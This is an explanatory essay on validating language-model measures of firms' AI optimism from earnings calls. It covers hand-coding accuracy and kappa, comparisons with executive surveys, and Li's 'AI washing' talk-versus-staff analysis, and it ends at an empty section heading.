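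When few firms are pessimistic about AI, even a good model can be wrong about many of the firms it labels negative. If 40 of 1,000 firms are pessimists and the rest are optimists, a model that mislabels 5 percent of each group will label 38 pessimists and 48 optimists negative. More than half of the firms labeled negative are then optimists, even though the model labels 95 percent of all firms correctly.

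Averaging over a firm's sentences turns a yes-or-no label into a percentage, but a ranking of firms by that percentage can look informative and reflect only luck. Suppose every firm has the same outlook, each sentence has a 95 percent chance of being positive, and each firm contributes ten sentences. About 60 percent of the firms would then score 100, another 32 percent would score 90, and the rest would score lower.

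A score near its maximum also can't rise much. The share of sentences describing productivity as rising is already 95 percent, so it could increase by at most 5 points even if managers doubled the gain they expect from AI.

Perhaps for this reason, researchers who relate AI talk to firms' finances tend to measure how much a firm talks about AI. Liu compared the accounts of firms that had mentioned AI on earnings calls with those of firms that hadn't, and did not use the positive label. Ca' Zorzi and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of exposure to generative AI came with 0.26 percent higher quarterly excess returns on a firm's shares. The San Francisco Fed's dictionary measure, which Kalyani and Li use to sort firms, mixes tone with the amount of talk. The amount varies between firms, but a company can talk about AI for many reasons, including repeated questions from analysts.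 Exposure is therefore different from optimism, and findings about one don't carry over to the other.

### Questions that tell firms apart

A better question would ask about something on which optimistic managers differ, such as the size of the effect they expect. Liu's significance label does vary across the texts, but the prompt doesn't define "moderate" or "high", and a single sentence from a filing rarely gives a size, so much of the variation may come from the model guessing. To capture differences between managers, a question about size needs fixed thresholds, such as whether the firm expects AI to save more than 5 percent of its costs.

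Judging whether a manager gives a number at all is easier. Goldman Sachs counts how many S&P 500 companies do so. In the second quarter of 2026, 11 percent gave a figure for AI's effect so far on a particular use, such as coding or customer support, and 2 percent gave one for its effect on earnings, according to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*. An earlier count in Fortune (2026) had 10 and 1 percent. Eleven percent is roughly 55 firms, enough for a comparison, while 2 percent is about ten. Most firms probably also give no number for the effects they expect.

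When a firm predicts a percentage saving from AI, the model should record what the figure is a percentage of. A firm that expects AI to cut the cost of handling claims by 20 percent, when claims handling makes up 5 percent of its costs, expects to save 1 percent overall. A rival that predicts a 3 percent saving across the company expects to save three times as much as a share of total costs, even though its stated figure is smaller.

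A separate field for the date when a firm expects gains would also distinguish firms. In Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026), Kalyani, one of the St. Louis Fed economists, says that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread. The share of AI productivity sentences that are about the future has held steady since 2023. Firms may be repeatedly postponing the same gains, or achieving some and then predicting new ones. With dates, a researcher could check whether a firm that promised a gain for 2025 reported it or moved the date.

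Jaworski and Sutton instead have the model rate how concrete a passage is on a three-point scale. A risk statement such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" gets the lowest rating because it could appear in any company's report. A statement that the company is allocating £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with European law by a given quarter gets the highest. In 2025, 41.2 percent of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 percent did so in a way that earned the top rating. That is about one in ten of the reports that a simple count would treat alike.

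Jia and colleagues similarly distinguish initiatives from mere mentions, and they find differences between industries. Mirova's *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of their paper, covers 6,163 calls by 2,015 firms. After ChatGPT's release, talk of initiatives increased more among firms in industries whose work is more exposed to AI. Firms in industries with greater cybersecurity threats or more customer operations became more negative and were less likely to mention concrete action. These patterns make economic sense, and random labels would be unlikely to produce them.

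Concreteness is still different from optimism. A manager may expect a great deal from AI but keep the details from competitors, while another may describe a small pilot in exact figures. The Financial Times found that companies stated most of the benefits they anticipated only vaguely, so many of them would get "not stated" for size, date and amount. Unless a researcher keeps those answers separate, as with silence about AI, a firm that withholds details will appear to expect little.

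## Comparing the scores with human coding

The most direct way to check a model's labels is to have people label some of the same texts and count how often the labels match. Neither Liu nor the St. Louis Fed economists report doing this, and Jha and colleagues could see the model's answers when they judged its work. Rice and Guerrini made this comparison for remarks about AI on earnings calls, but they tested whether a model can identify which firms use AI now, which is easier than identifying what managers expect from AI.

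### Drawing and labelling the sample

A hand-coded sample starts with a codebook, a set of written rules that define each label and explain how to settle borderline cases. The researcher then draws texts at random from those the model will score, so that the sample has roughly the same mix of years, industries and kinds of remark as the full set. Coders should read exactly the same text the model is given, because a coder who reads the whole call is doing a different task from a model given only a sentence and its two neighbours.

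At least two people label every text without seeing each other's labels or the model's. The researcher measures how often they agree before they discuss anything, because coders who have talked a case through will usually agree on it even if the codebook was unclear. The coders then settle their disagreements together or ask a third person to decide, and the researcher tests the model against the resulting labels. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, recommend much the same procedure. They add that researchers should code some texts themselves to find where their own definition is vague.

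The researcher also needs to split the sample. One part is for developing the prompt by trying out versions, looking at the errors and rewriting the instructions. The other part stays untouched until the prompt is final. The prompt may end up fitted to quirks of the development texts, in which case testing on those texts would make it look more accurate than it would be on new ones. In slides from May 2026, Asirvatham and colleagues similarly advise researchers to settle the prompt and the metrics, then freeze the benchmark before reporting results.

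The sample doesn't have to be huge. If a model agrees with the coders on 87 percent of the texts, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way with 500 texts and about 9 points with 50.

### Rice and Guerrini's 500 sentences

Rice and Guerrini used their 176 search terms to find 279,857 sentences that might be about AI. They and a research assistant then independently labelled a random 500 of these sentences and went through their disagreements together. They ended up with 262 sentences that showed the company using AI and 238 that did not. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they say they compared the coders' labels but don't give a rate of agreement, so it is hard to know how well a model could have done on this task.

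They used the 500 sentences to test six OpenAI models with three prompts each. For the full run they chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with a prompt that asks for a 1 if the company is currently deploying, using, piloting or investing in AI, and a 0 for general commentary and for plans that will not materialise within three months. Internal tools and hiring for AI projects count as a 1. The model also returns a confidence score, which has to be above 50 for a 1 and below 50 for a 0.

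Some of the sentences that the coders rejected could easily be mistaken for evidence that a firm uses AI. Infineon, a chipmaker, called the spread of AI "an extremely attractive opportunity for us", which is an aspiration. SES AI, a battery company, welcomed listeners to the "SES AI" earnings call, so a keyword count would find AI there even if the managers never discussed it.

Rice and Guerrini don't publish the sentences that the model got wrong, but their tests show which way models tend to err. One of the three prompts was shorter and didn't explain what should count as a 0. With this prompt, all six models accepted too many sentences, and the coders had rejected between 27 and 38 percent of the sentences that the models accepted. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was 74 percent with the shorter prompt and 86 percent with the one that Rice and Guerrini chose. Asirvatham and colleagues found that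 100 rewordings of a prompt barely changed a model's ratings, but those rewordings all had the same meaning, whereas the shorter prompt left out a rule.

In slides from June 2026, Rice and Guerrini report that the final classifier agreed with the hand labels on 87.2 percent of the 500 sentences. Agreement was 94 to 100 percent for confidence scores of 29 or lower and 90 or higher. It was 86 percent among the 108 sentences with scores in the forties and only 71 percent among the 52 with scores in the seventies, although a score of 75 suggests fairly high confidence. These two groups make up about a third of the sample but contain nearly half of the errors, so a researcher with time to read more sentences should start with those in the same score ranges.

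Rice and Guerrini also used the 500 sentences to choose the prompt. They compared all 18 combinations of model and prompt on the same sentences that supplied the reported accuracy, with no held-back test. The harm is probably small. In the March figures, six of the combinations scored between 86 and 87 percent, and the one they chose was not the top scorer, so luck can't have added much. The chosen model's accuracy rose from 86.0 percent in March to 87.2 percent in June, a difference of six sentences. Further adjustments to suit the 500 sentences could have produced this rise. Testing on another 300 sentences, labelled after the prompt was final, would settle the matter.

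The 87.2 percent also doesn't show that a score measures expectations accurately. Under the three-month rule, a detailed forecast for 2028 gets the same 0 as an empty remark about AI.

The classifier's task was also one of the easier ones. Rice and Guerrini used a second prompt to sort the 262 positive sentences by whether the firm used AI in its products, internally, or both, with "unclear" as a fourth option. The model matched the coders on 67.9 percent of them. Since the coders had labelled 166 of the sentences "product", a program that gave every sentence that label would have matched them on 63 percent.

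Rice and Guerrini used the resulting adoption measure to match 1,296 adopters to similar firms that had never adopted AI, and found that the adopters' employment growth was about one percentage point a year lower after adoption. When they split the data at ChatGPT's release, the drop was statistically significant only after the release, at about 0.7 points. They caution that restructuring plans they couldn't observe might explain the drop.

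### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

Rice and Guerrini's March paper gives enough detail to reconstruct how the model's labels compared with the coders':

| | Coders: uses AI | Coders: does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: uses AI | 241 | 49 | 290 |
| Model: does not | 21 | 189 | 210 |
| Total | 262 | 238 | 500 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the model and the coders agree, here (241 + 189)/500, or 86.0 percent. Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that the coders confirm, 241/290 or 83.1 percent. Recall is the share of the coders' positive labels that the model finds, 241/262 or 92.0 percent. The recall figure covers only sentences that contain a search term. A manager's sentence that describes an AI tool without using any of the 176 terms could not have entered the sample, so it does not count as a miss.

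The table also shows that the model wrongly accepted 49 of the 238 sentences that the coders rejected, or 21 percent. This matters more for firms than for sentences, because Rice and Guerrini count a firm as using AI in a quarter if the model accepts even one sentence. Calls with at least one flagged sentence have about five on average. If a manager makes five general remarks about AI and the errors are independent, the chance that the model accepts at least one is

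1 − 0.79⁵ = 0.69.

Remarks on the same call resemble each other, so the errors probably aren't independent, which would lower the figure. Rice and Guerrini's preferred measure also requires two positive quarters in a row, which removes some of the false alarms. Still, accuracy for firms may differ from the 86 percent found for sentences. To measure it, someone would have to code a sample of whole calls.

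Accuracy has another weakness, which is that two sets of labels can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the coders and the model would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept its own share of positives. In Rice and Guerrini's sample, the coders labelled 52.4 percent of the sentences positive and the model 58 percent, so chance agreement is 0.524 × 0.58 + 0.476 × 0.42, or 0.504. Kappa is then (0.860 − 0.504)/(1 − 0.504), or 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

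The correction is modest here because the sentences split almost evenly. It is far more important for a question such as whether a firm is positive about AI, since Liu and the St. Louis Fed economists both found that about 95 percent of labels were positive. Suppose that the coders and the model each call 95 percent of texts positive, entirely at random and without reading a word. Both say "positive" for 0.95 × 0.95 of the texts and both say "negative" for 0.05 × 0.05. They agree on

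0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905,

or 90.5 percent of the texts. Chance agreement is also 0.905, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), which is zero.

Precision and recall are both 95 percent for the positive label but 5 percent for the negative label, so a researcher who calculates them only for the positive label will miss the problem. A study of AI optimism should therefore report both for the pessimists, who are hard to find.

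A simple random sample contains few pessimists, though. If they make up 4 percent of the texts, 500 texts will include about 20. The researcher can instead draw more of the texts that the model labelled negative and then weight the results back to the true shares. Say the model labels 5,000 of 100,000 texts negative. Coders read 250 of these and confirm 150. They also read 250 of the texts labelled positive and confirm 240. In the full set, that implies:

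- 3,000 pessimistic texts that the model found (60 percent of 5,000)
- 3,800 pessimistic texts that it missed (4 percent of 95,000)

Overall accuracy is 94 percent, but recall for the pessimists is 44 percent (3,000 of 6,800). An economist who used these scores to compare optimists with pessimists would have put more than half of the pessimists in the wrong group. Kappa is 0.48, which is low enough to suggest a problem even though accuracy is high.

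Kappa also needs care because it depends on how common each label is. If two coders each label 5 percent of the texts negative and agree on 96 percent of all texts, their kappa is only 0.58. Two coders who each label half the texts negative would get almost the same kappa by agreeing on 79 percent. Publishing the whole table of counts is best, because readers can then calculate any statistic they like. For a scale with five ordered answers, researchers can also use a weighted kappa, which treats confusing "increase" with "large increase" as a smaller error than confusing "increase" with "decrease".

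### How closely models match people

A model's accuracy on one question is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Asirvatham and colleagues therefore collected more than 300 human-labelled datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and turned them into 1,141 yes-or-no tasks with up to 200 texts each. A typical task might be to decide whether a newspaper article is about sport, or whether a speech opposes immigration. GPT-5's median accuracy was 85 percent. The median for GPT-4.1-mini, the model that Rice and Guerrini used, was 80 percent.

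The spread is at least as informative as the median. GPT-5 scored between 71 and 95 percent on the middle half of the tasks and about 50 percent or less on the worst tenth, which is no better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. Bad human labels may explain some of those failures. But a researcher with a new question about AI and staffing can't tell from the median whether GPT-5 will do well or badly on it.

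Asirvatham and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that manual validation helps but is unnecessary in many cases. In their May slides, they wrote that "validation remains necessary". Their results fit the later statement better.

Asirvatham and colleagues also asked whether the model does as well as a person would. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because people disagree with each other a lot. For example, when five people rated the politeness of the message "No, I didn't know that. Where does this 'rule' come from?" from 0 to 100, their ratings ran from 12.5 to 70.8. GPT-5 gave it 48. For 23 kinds of rating, the researchers compared the model's correlation with the average human score to each person's correlation with the average of the others. GPT-5 did better than the individual people on 13, worse on 3 and about the same on 7.

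This is less relevant to earnings calls than it seems, because for 21 of the 23 ratings the model had no passage to interpret. It got a country's name and a year, and had to rate features such as press freedom from what it had learned in training. Only politeness and formality required it to judge a text. GPT-5 did better than the individual raters on politeness and worse on formality.

*From Detection to Characterization* (2026) is closer to the problem of judging managers' beliefs, because its coders had to judge what a writer was trying to do. It studies ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke anger, on Japanese social media. Two people who could not see the model's labels agreed with each other on 78.5 percent of the posts, with a kappa of 0.57. The GPT model agreed with one of them on 75.0 percent and with the other on 74.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.50 in both cases. The model's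 agreement looks close to the best one could expect, since the two people agreed with each other only slightly more often, but the results also show that careful readers often disagree about a writer's intention.

Economists could also copy the design of *A golden era for open-ended questions* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026), which compares models with student assistants at coding about 1,400 open-ended survey answers and measures both against the researchers' own coding. This shows what a project would gain or lose by replacing its paid coders with a model, a choice projects often face in practice.

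### What published studies do

Many published studies fall short of these standards. Desai and colleagues reviewed 2,143 papers that appeared in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, covering 50 separate measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for 8 of these tasks. For 28 of the other 42, they used only one kind of evidence, most often a comparison with another measure of the same concept, such as human labels.

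The human labels were sometimes weak. Five of the papers didn't report how well their coders agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. One study checked 50 posts out of 68,000. Many papers used plain percentage agreement, which gives the misleading 90.5 percent in the example above. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Coders with the same training may interpret an undefined concept in the same way, but nobody knows how a model interprets it.

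Desai and colleagues also found that few papers explain what happened when a model gave no usable answer. Rice and Guerrini report labels for 252,065 of the 279,857 sentences they flagged, but don't explain what happened to the other 10 percent. If those sentences were longer or stranger than the rest, leaving them out could change the results.

The journals in the review cover political science, sociology, psychology and general social science, so its counts don't describe economics. Economists seem to have similar habits, since several studies of AI talk on earnings calls and in filings report no human comparison. Hand labels are also worth the trouble because economists can use them to correct their estimates for the model's errors.

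### What coders cannot see

Even careful human coding can't show whether a manager believes what the transcript says. A chief executive who has just persuaded the board to pay for an expensive AI programme might tell analysts that it will transform productivity, while privately doubting it. Two coders and a model would all record "productivity: increase". On a sample of such statements, they would agree perfectly, but every score would be wrong about what the speaker believes.

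Coders and models can also make the same mistake about an honest manager's statement. A manager who says "We are investing heavily in AI" may be spending only because competitors are, and expect to end up no better off. But the statement can be read as expecting large gains, because companies rarely spend money on things they think will fail. If the codebook doesn't forbid that inference, both the coders and the model are likely to make it, and their agreement then reflects a shared assumption about how companies behave.

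A researcher can test for this kind of error with passages that contain what usually accompanies the construct but not the construct itself. For example, Desai and colleagues would test a measure of how safe people feel in their neighbourhood on comments that complain about the area but raise no safety concerns. For AI, the passages could praise the technology or announce spending on it without stating any effect on the firm. The right answer to a question about productivity would then be "not stated". If a model keeps answering "increase", its scores reflect enthusiasm about AI rather than stated effects on productivity.

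Who does the coding also matters. Rice and Guerrini wrote the definition of AI use and then helped to label the sentences, so the agreement shows that the model can follow their definition. Another coder might think that a firm investing in AI isn't yet using it, and reject some of the sentences Rice and Guerrini accepted. Desai and colleagues warn that a researcher who relies only on agreement with earlier labels may carry a poor definition into the new measure. Coders who read old calls may also remember which companies later cut staff. Removing names and dates from the passages helps with this problem.

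Either a model or a human coder can be more accurate, but only an outside fact can show which is. Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT and one human reader guess which arguments had won debates on Reddit, a discussion site. GPT was right 68.5 percent of the time and the reader 60 percent. With only 150 cases and one reader, this is weak evidence that GPT was better, but both could be checked against the actual winners. An earnings call comes with no record of what the manager really thought. More coders would give a more dependable reading of the transcript, but they would still have only the manager's public words to go on.

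## Comparing the scores with what executives say in surveys

Researchers can survey executives directly and in confidence. If an expectation score captures what executives believe, executives at firms with higher scores should give higher survey answers. These answers measure belief imperfectly, because an executive may answer carelessly or misread the question. But investors don't see the answers, so if an executive's answer agrees with what the executive said on the call, the executive probably wasn't just telling investors what they wanted to hear.

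### Planned investment

The best firm-level test of this kind concerns capital spending, not AI. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha and co-authors used GPT-3.5 to score 74,429 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. They asked the model how each firm planned to change its capital spending over the next year, with the same five answers and the same scale from −1 to 1 as the AI Economy Score. The Duke survey asks finance chiefs almost the same question, about the percentage change they expect in their company's capital spending over the next 12 months. The researchers paired each of 1,338 survey answers with a call by the same company in the same quarter.

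The two measures moved together. On average, finance chiefs expected to cut spending by 8.9 percent where the call scored below −0.2 and to raise it by 11.2 percent where it scored above 0.2.

The correlation is small, though the paper calls it strong. It is statistically significant at the 1 percent level, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the score explains only 1.4 percent of the variation in the survey answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. Firms with scores one standard deviation higher expected spending growth 4 percentage points higher on average, which is a tenth of a standard deviation of the survey answers. If both measures followed a bell curve, the firm with the higher score in a random pair would also have the higher survey answer about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

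Some of this weakness isn't the model's fault. About half of the calls scored zero, often because managers didn't discuss capital spending, so a finance chief who planned a 20 percent increase without mentioning it would have scored zero. Percentage changes are also volatile, since a company that spent little last year can double its spending with one new building. Random noise in either measure lowers the correlation:

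observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of answers),

where each reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If half the variation in each measure were noise, the true correlation would be 0.12/0.5, or 0.24. That is still low.

The match was weaker for employment, which matters more to research on AI. In September 2025 slides for *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, an employment score explained 0.7 percent of the variation in finance chiefs' hiring expectations, a correlation of about 0.08. A dividend score explained 2.3 percent. A newer model that reads whole calls might improve on GPT-3.5, but it can't detect plans that managers never mention. On this evidence, the scores can separate large groups of firms but are poor predictors of any one finance chief's answers.

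### What executives expect from AI

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey to ask executives about AI's effects on their own firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. They used existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. Most respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. In the United States and Britain, recruiters first telephone respondents to confirm their positions, and respondents are not paid.

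The survey asks executives how AI has affected their firm's number of employees and sales per employee over the past three years, and what effect they expect over the next three. Of the five possible answers, Yotzov and colleagues count a large increase or decrease (more than 5 percent) as 7.5 percent, a small one as 2.5 percent, and no effect as zero.

Executives reported little effect so far. More than 90 percent said that AI had not changed employment at their firm, and 89 percent said that it had not changed productivity. They expected more over the next three years:

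| Expected effect of AI over three years | All four countries | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity (sales per employee) | +1.4% | +2.3% |
| Employment | −0.7% | −1.2% |

The four-country figures imply that output would rise by about 0.8 percent. British firms that expected job losses said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. A prompt that covers only layoffs would therefore miss much of the expected reduction in jobs.

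These averages depend on the values given to the answers. For productivity, 60 percent of executives expected no effect, 25 percent a small gain and 12 percent a large one. That gives

0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 = 1.5 percent,

and the few who expected a loss bring it down to about 1.4. More than half of the average comes from the 12 percent who chose "large", and nobody knows how large a gain they had in mind. If it was 15 percent, the average would be about 2.3 percent. The survey shows well how many executives expect a gain, but it is less informative about the size.

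### Why earnings calls sound more optimistic

In the Financial Times analysis that The Irish Times reprinted, 87 percent of the earnings calls that mentioned AI were wholly positive about it. In the survey, only 37 percent of executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firm. Both figures can be right without managers misleading anyone.

Much of the difference may arise because executives who expect AI to have no effect say so in a survey but needn't mention AI on a call. In the survey, 60 percent expected no effect, 37 percent expected a gain and about 3 percent expected a loss. Without the first group, 93 percent (37/40) were positive, which is similar to the share of calls that were wholly positive. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered only productivity, in four countries, while the calls include everything large American companies say on them about AI. But it shows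 that calls can be almost unanimously optimistic even if most executives expect no effect.

The labels also don't capture the size of the expected gain. With the same assigned values, the executives who expected a gain expected about 4 percent over three years on average. A manager with that expectation can truthfully tell analysts that AI will make the company more productive, and a model will give the statement the same label as a promise to double output per worker. Calls rarely contain enough numbers to tell the two apart. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley count in which a quarter of S&P 500 companies mentioned at least one quantifiable impact from AI in the first three months of 2026, up from 13 percent a year earlier.

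The earnings calls and the surveys also cover different firms. The calls come from listed companies, which are mostly large, while the German panel accepts firms with a single employee. Among the British firms, larger ones expected bigger productivity gains and job losses. Firms in information and communications expected AI to raise productivity by 2.8 percent, twice the four-country average, and technology companies also talk about AI the most.

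The Financial Times analysis describes executives' remarks on earnings calls as sales pitches. Salesmanship probably also adds to the optimism, but these data can't show by how much. To find out, a researcher would have to compare what the same manager says in public and in confidence.

Confidential answers aren't a perfect standard either. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives at about the same time. On average, these executives said AI raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the gain at about 0.3 percent over three years. These estimates differ widely, although Baslandze and colleagues write that the two surveys generally agree.

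The definition of productivity probably explains a good part of the gap. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated productivity from AI's effects on revenue and employment, the gain for 2025 fell to about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance and 0.4 percent in the other sectors. They suggest that revenue takes time to catch up with improvements that executives already see. Executives may also overrate tools their companies have paid for. Either way, a score for "productivity" could match one survey but not the other, so a researcher has to decide in advance which definition the score should follow.

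Small changes in wording can matter as much. In October 2025, 10 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods and services. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and by December the share was 18 percent. AI use was growing, but it probably did not grow that much in two months.

### Predicting an answer instead of reading a belief

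In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham and colleagues instead had a model predict individual finance chiefs' survey answers. The November 2026 version uses 6,075 answers from 2002 to 2025, in which finance chiefs of listed companies rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100 for the Duke survey. For each answer, the researchers told GPT-5.4 to respond as that executive on the survey date. The prompt contained a company profile, up to 12 of the executive's earlier answers, and the model's earlier forecasts for that executive. The model could also search the web, with instructions to ignore anything published after the survey date. The researchers ran each prompt three times and averaged the results.

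The forecasts explained 27 percent of the variation in the real answers, a correlation of about 0.52. Accuracy depended heavily on how often the executive had answered before:

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| One to three | 33% |
| More than three | 49% |

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt and reran the same 3,594 forecasts. The company profile and web search together explained about 10 percent of the variation. The executive's own history explained 31 percent without either, and the full prompt explained 38 percent. The forecasts still helped to predict the new answer after the researchers controlled for the previous quarter's answer, so the model wasn't only repeating it. The model explained 24 percent of the variation in optimism about the executive's own company, but only 7 percent in expected revenue growth. An expected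 productivity gain from AI is also a percentage, so it may be similarly hard to predict.

The model's forecasts varied less than the real answers. Within a quarter, their standard deviation averaged 12.3 points, about 75 percent of the finance chiefs' 16.5. The ratio was 90 percent for executives whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 26 percent for those answering for the first time, whose forecasts were nearly the same.

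Predicting an answer is a different task from reading a stated belief. If a finance chief has answered about 70 for three years, 70 is a good guess for next quarter, even without new evidence of what the executive thinks. Similarly, a good forecaster would guess that a software company expects large gains from AI, because software companies usually do. A model scoring a call should instead output "not stated" if the managers say nothing about AI's effects, even when a guess would probably be correct.

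The two tasks also call for different amounts of spread:

- real answer = forecast + what the forecast couldn't foresee
- score = real belief + error

A good forecast varies less than the real answers because it leaves out what can't be foreseen, so the 75 percent is not a fault in itself. As forecasts, the model's numbers varied too much. When they were 10 points apart, the real answers were only 5.7 points apart on average. But the numbers still varied less than the real answers, whereas a score with random errors varies more than the beliefs it measures. An economist who treated them as measured beliefs would therefore conclude that finance chiefs agree more than they do.

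For now, this method is a poor substitute for asking executives about AI. Few executives have answered enough questions about AI to give the model a useful history of answers. Without that history, the forecasts were weak even for a question the Duke survey has asked for decades. Graham and colleagues expect the forecasts to get worse if people stop answering the survey.

### The study that is missing

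No study appears to have matched executives' survey answers about AI with scores of their own companies' calls or filings. The nearest comparison is in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5-mini to rate companies' AI adoption from 1 to 5 based on their annual reports. Across industries, the ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey. This is encouraging, but the correlation could be high even if the model couldn't tell one software company from another, because software companies will rank high and utilities low on almost any measure of AI use. The comparison also covers adoption rather than expectations.

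Most of the data for a better study already exist. The Duke survey asked its panel about AI in late 2025, and Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year. A researcher could prompt the model with the survey's own question about the call closest to the survey date, using the same three-year horizon and the same five answers plus "not stated". The researcher should score the finance chief's remarks separately, because the finance chief often fills in the survey. Because transcripts are public, an outside team could score them and send the scores to the survey's staff, who would do the matching and keep the survey responses confidential.

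Finding enough firms is the harder problem. Graham and colleagues' data contain about 65 answers from listed companies per quarter. If 35 percent of those companies mention AI on their calls, as Rice and Guerrini found for listed firms generally, one survey would yield about 23 usable pairs. A researcher needs about 85 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 540 for a correlation of 0.12, like the one for capital spending. The study would therefore have to combine several rounds of the survey, and probably several countries.

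Surveying a second executive at some of the firms would also help show whether a low correlation between scores and answers means that the scores are poor or that executives at the same firm disagree. If two executives' answers had a correlation of only 0.5, even a perfect measure of what they have in common would have a correlation of at most 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either one's answers.

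The study should also include companies that don't mention AI, because the survey would show what their executives expect. Scoring these companies as zero would cause little error if their executives mostly expect no effect. But if many of them expect to cut jobs and would rather not say so in public, the zeros would hide some of the firms that economists most want to find.

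## Comparing the scores with what firms later do

Researchers can also look at what a firm later does. If a chief executive says in 2023 that AI will transform the company, they can check how many AI specialists the company employed, what it spent and which patents it filed over the next two years. These records don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer a survey.

An accurate score can still fail this test. Suppose a manager sincerely expects an AI tool to cut the claims staff by a tenth, but the tool doesn't work and the staff stays the same size. A model's answer of "large decrease" would correctly describe the manager's expectation but not what happened. The test can also pass a poor score. A program that ignored the transcripts and gave every large bank a high score might predict AI hiring fairly well, because large banks can afford AI specialists whatever their managers say.

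A score's failure to predict an outcome matters more when managers control that outcome. Managers decide how many engineers to hire and which servers to order. If they keep announcing such plans and don't carry them out, either the score is wrong about what they expect or they don't mean what they say. They have much less control over how productive AI makes their staff, so a failure to predict productivity is only weak evidence against the score.

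A correct prediction is stronger evidence when the score predicts changes within the same firm, because comparing a firm with itself removes the effect of fixed traits such as its industry. Even then, it shows only that the call contained information about the outcome. A manager who describes servers already on order gives such information without expressing any belief about AI's benefits.

Scores from earnings calls can predict what firms later do. The investment score in *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* predicted capital spending up to nine quarters ahead, and it also predicted research and development (R&D) and other intangible investment. Yet the shares of high-scoring firms later performed significantly worse than expected. One possible explanation is that managers carried out their plans but had been too optimistic about them, in which case the score accurately measured expectations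 that turned out to be wrong.

### AI talk and AI staff

Boyuan Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compares what US companies say about AI, which Li calls "talk", with the AI specialists they employ, which Li calls "walk". For each year, Li used a program that learns which words occur in similar contexts to find the 100 terms closest to "AI" on that year's earnings calls. Li then searched managers' prepared remarks for these terms and gave the matching text to ChatGPT with eight questions, here slightly shortened:

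1. Is the company actively investing in AI?
2. Is it outsourcing AI work or collaborating on it with other companies?
3. What is the main focus of the investment?
4. Does the investment require AI skills from employees?
5. Are the initiatives past, current or planned?
6. Does the company give specific evidence?
7. Do its claims align with measurable outcomes?
8. Has it outlined a clear long-term vision or road map?

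Only four of the answers affect the score. In the July 2025 draft, Li keeps a passage if the company is investing, the answer on outsourcing isn't "yes", the work requires AI skills and the initiative is current. The questions about evidence and measurable outcomes, which might have caught empty claims, play no part in the filter. Li then counts words in the passages that remain:

AI talk = 100 × sum of (term's similarity to "AI" × number of times it occurs) / total words.

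Suppose a manager speaks 3,000 words and says "machine learning" twice, with a similarity of 0.8, and "neural network" once, with a similarity of 0.7. The score is 100 × (1.6 + 0.7)/3,000, or 0.077. The language model selects which passages count, but the score measures how much the manager talks about AI, so a manager who mentions the firm's machine learning team six times scores higher than one who announces 500 AI hires in one sentence.

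The staff measure comes from employees' résumés:

AI walk = 100 × active AI-related positions / all active positions with descriptions in the previous quarter.

A position counts as AI-related if its description contains at least one of the year's 100 terms. People write their own résumés and may exaggerate their work with AI, so this measure may be inflated too.

Li's sample covers 721 firms and 20,135 firm-quarters between 2016 and mid-2024. It leaves out the information and technology industries, firms with fewer than 100 employees in the data, and firms that never discussed AI. Talk is zero in at least three-quarters of the firm-quarters, and AI-related positions average 0.39 percent of all positions.

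Firms that talked more about AI later had more AI staff than other firms in their industry. Li's estimates for the previous eight quarters add up to an AI share of positions about 0.8 percentage points higher for a firm whose talk had been one standard deviation higher throughout. But when Li compared each firm with itself at other times, the total was about 0.003 percentage points. Li concludes that lasting traits such as size explain most of the difference between firms, since large companies with money to spend both talk more about AI and hire more people to work on it.

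This result applies mainly to recent years. When Li split the sample at 2019, talk predicted later AI staff within firms in the earlier period, with six of the eight quarterly estimates statistically significant, but none was significant in the later period. Li takes this as a sign that AI washing has become more common. Technology may also have changed how firms follow through, because a firm that subscribed to an AI assistant in 2023 needed fewer specialists than one that built its own system in 2017.

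One standard deviation more AI staff was associated with roughly 28 percent more AI patents in the next quarter, while one standard deviation more talk about AI was associated with about 3 percent fewer. This supports using the staff measure to identify firms that develop AI. It is weaker evidence that the measure identifies firms that use AI, because a retailer that uses AI to plan shifts, for example, has nothing to patent.

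### A current project or a plan

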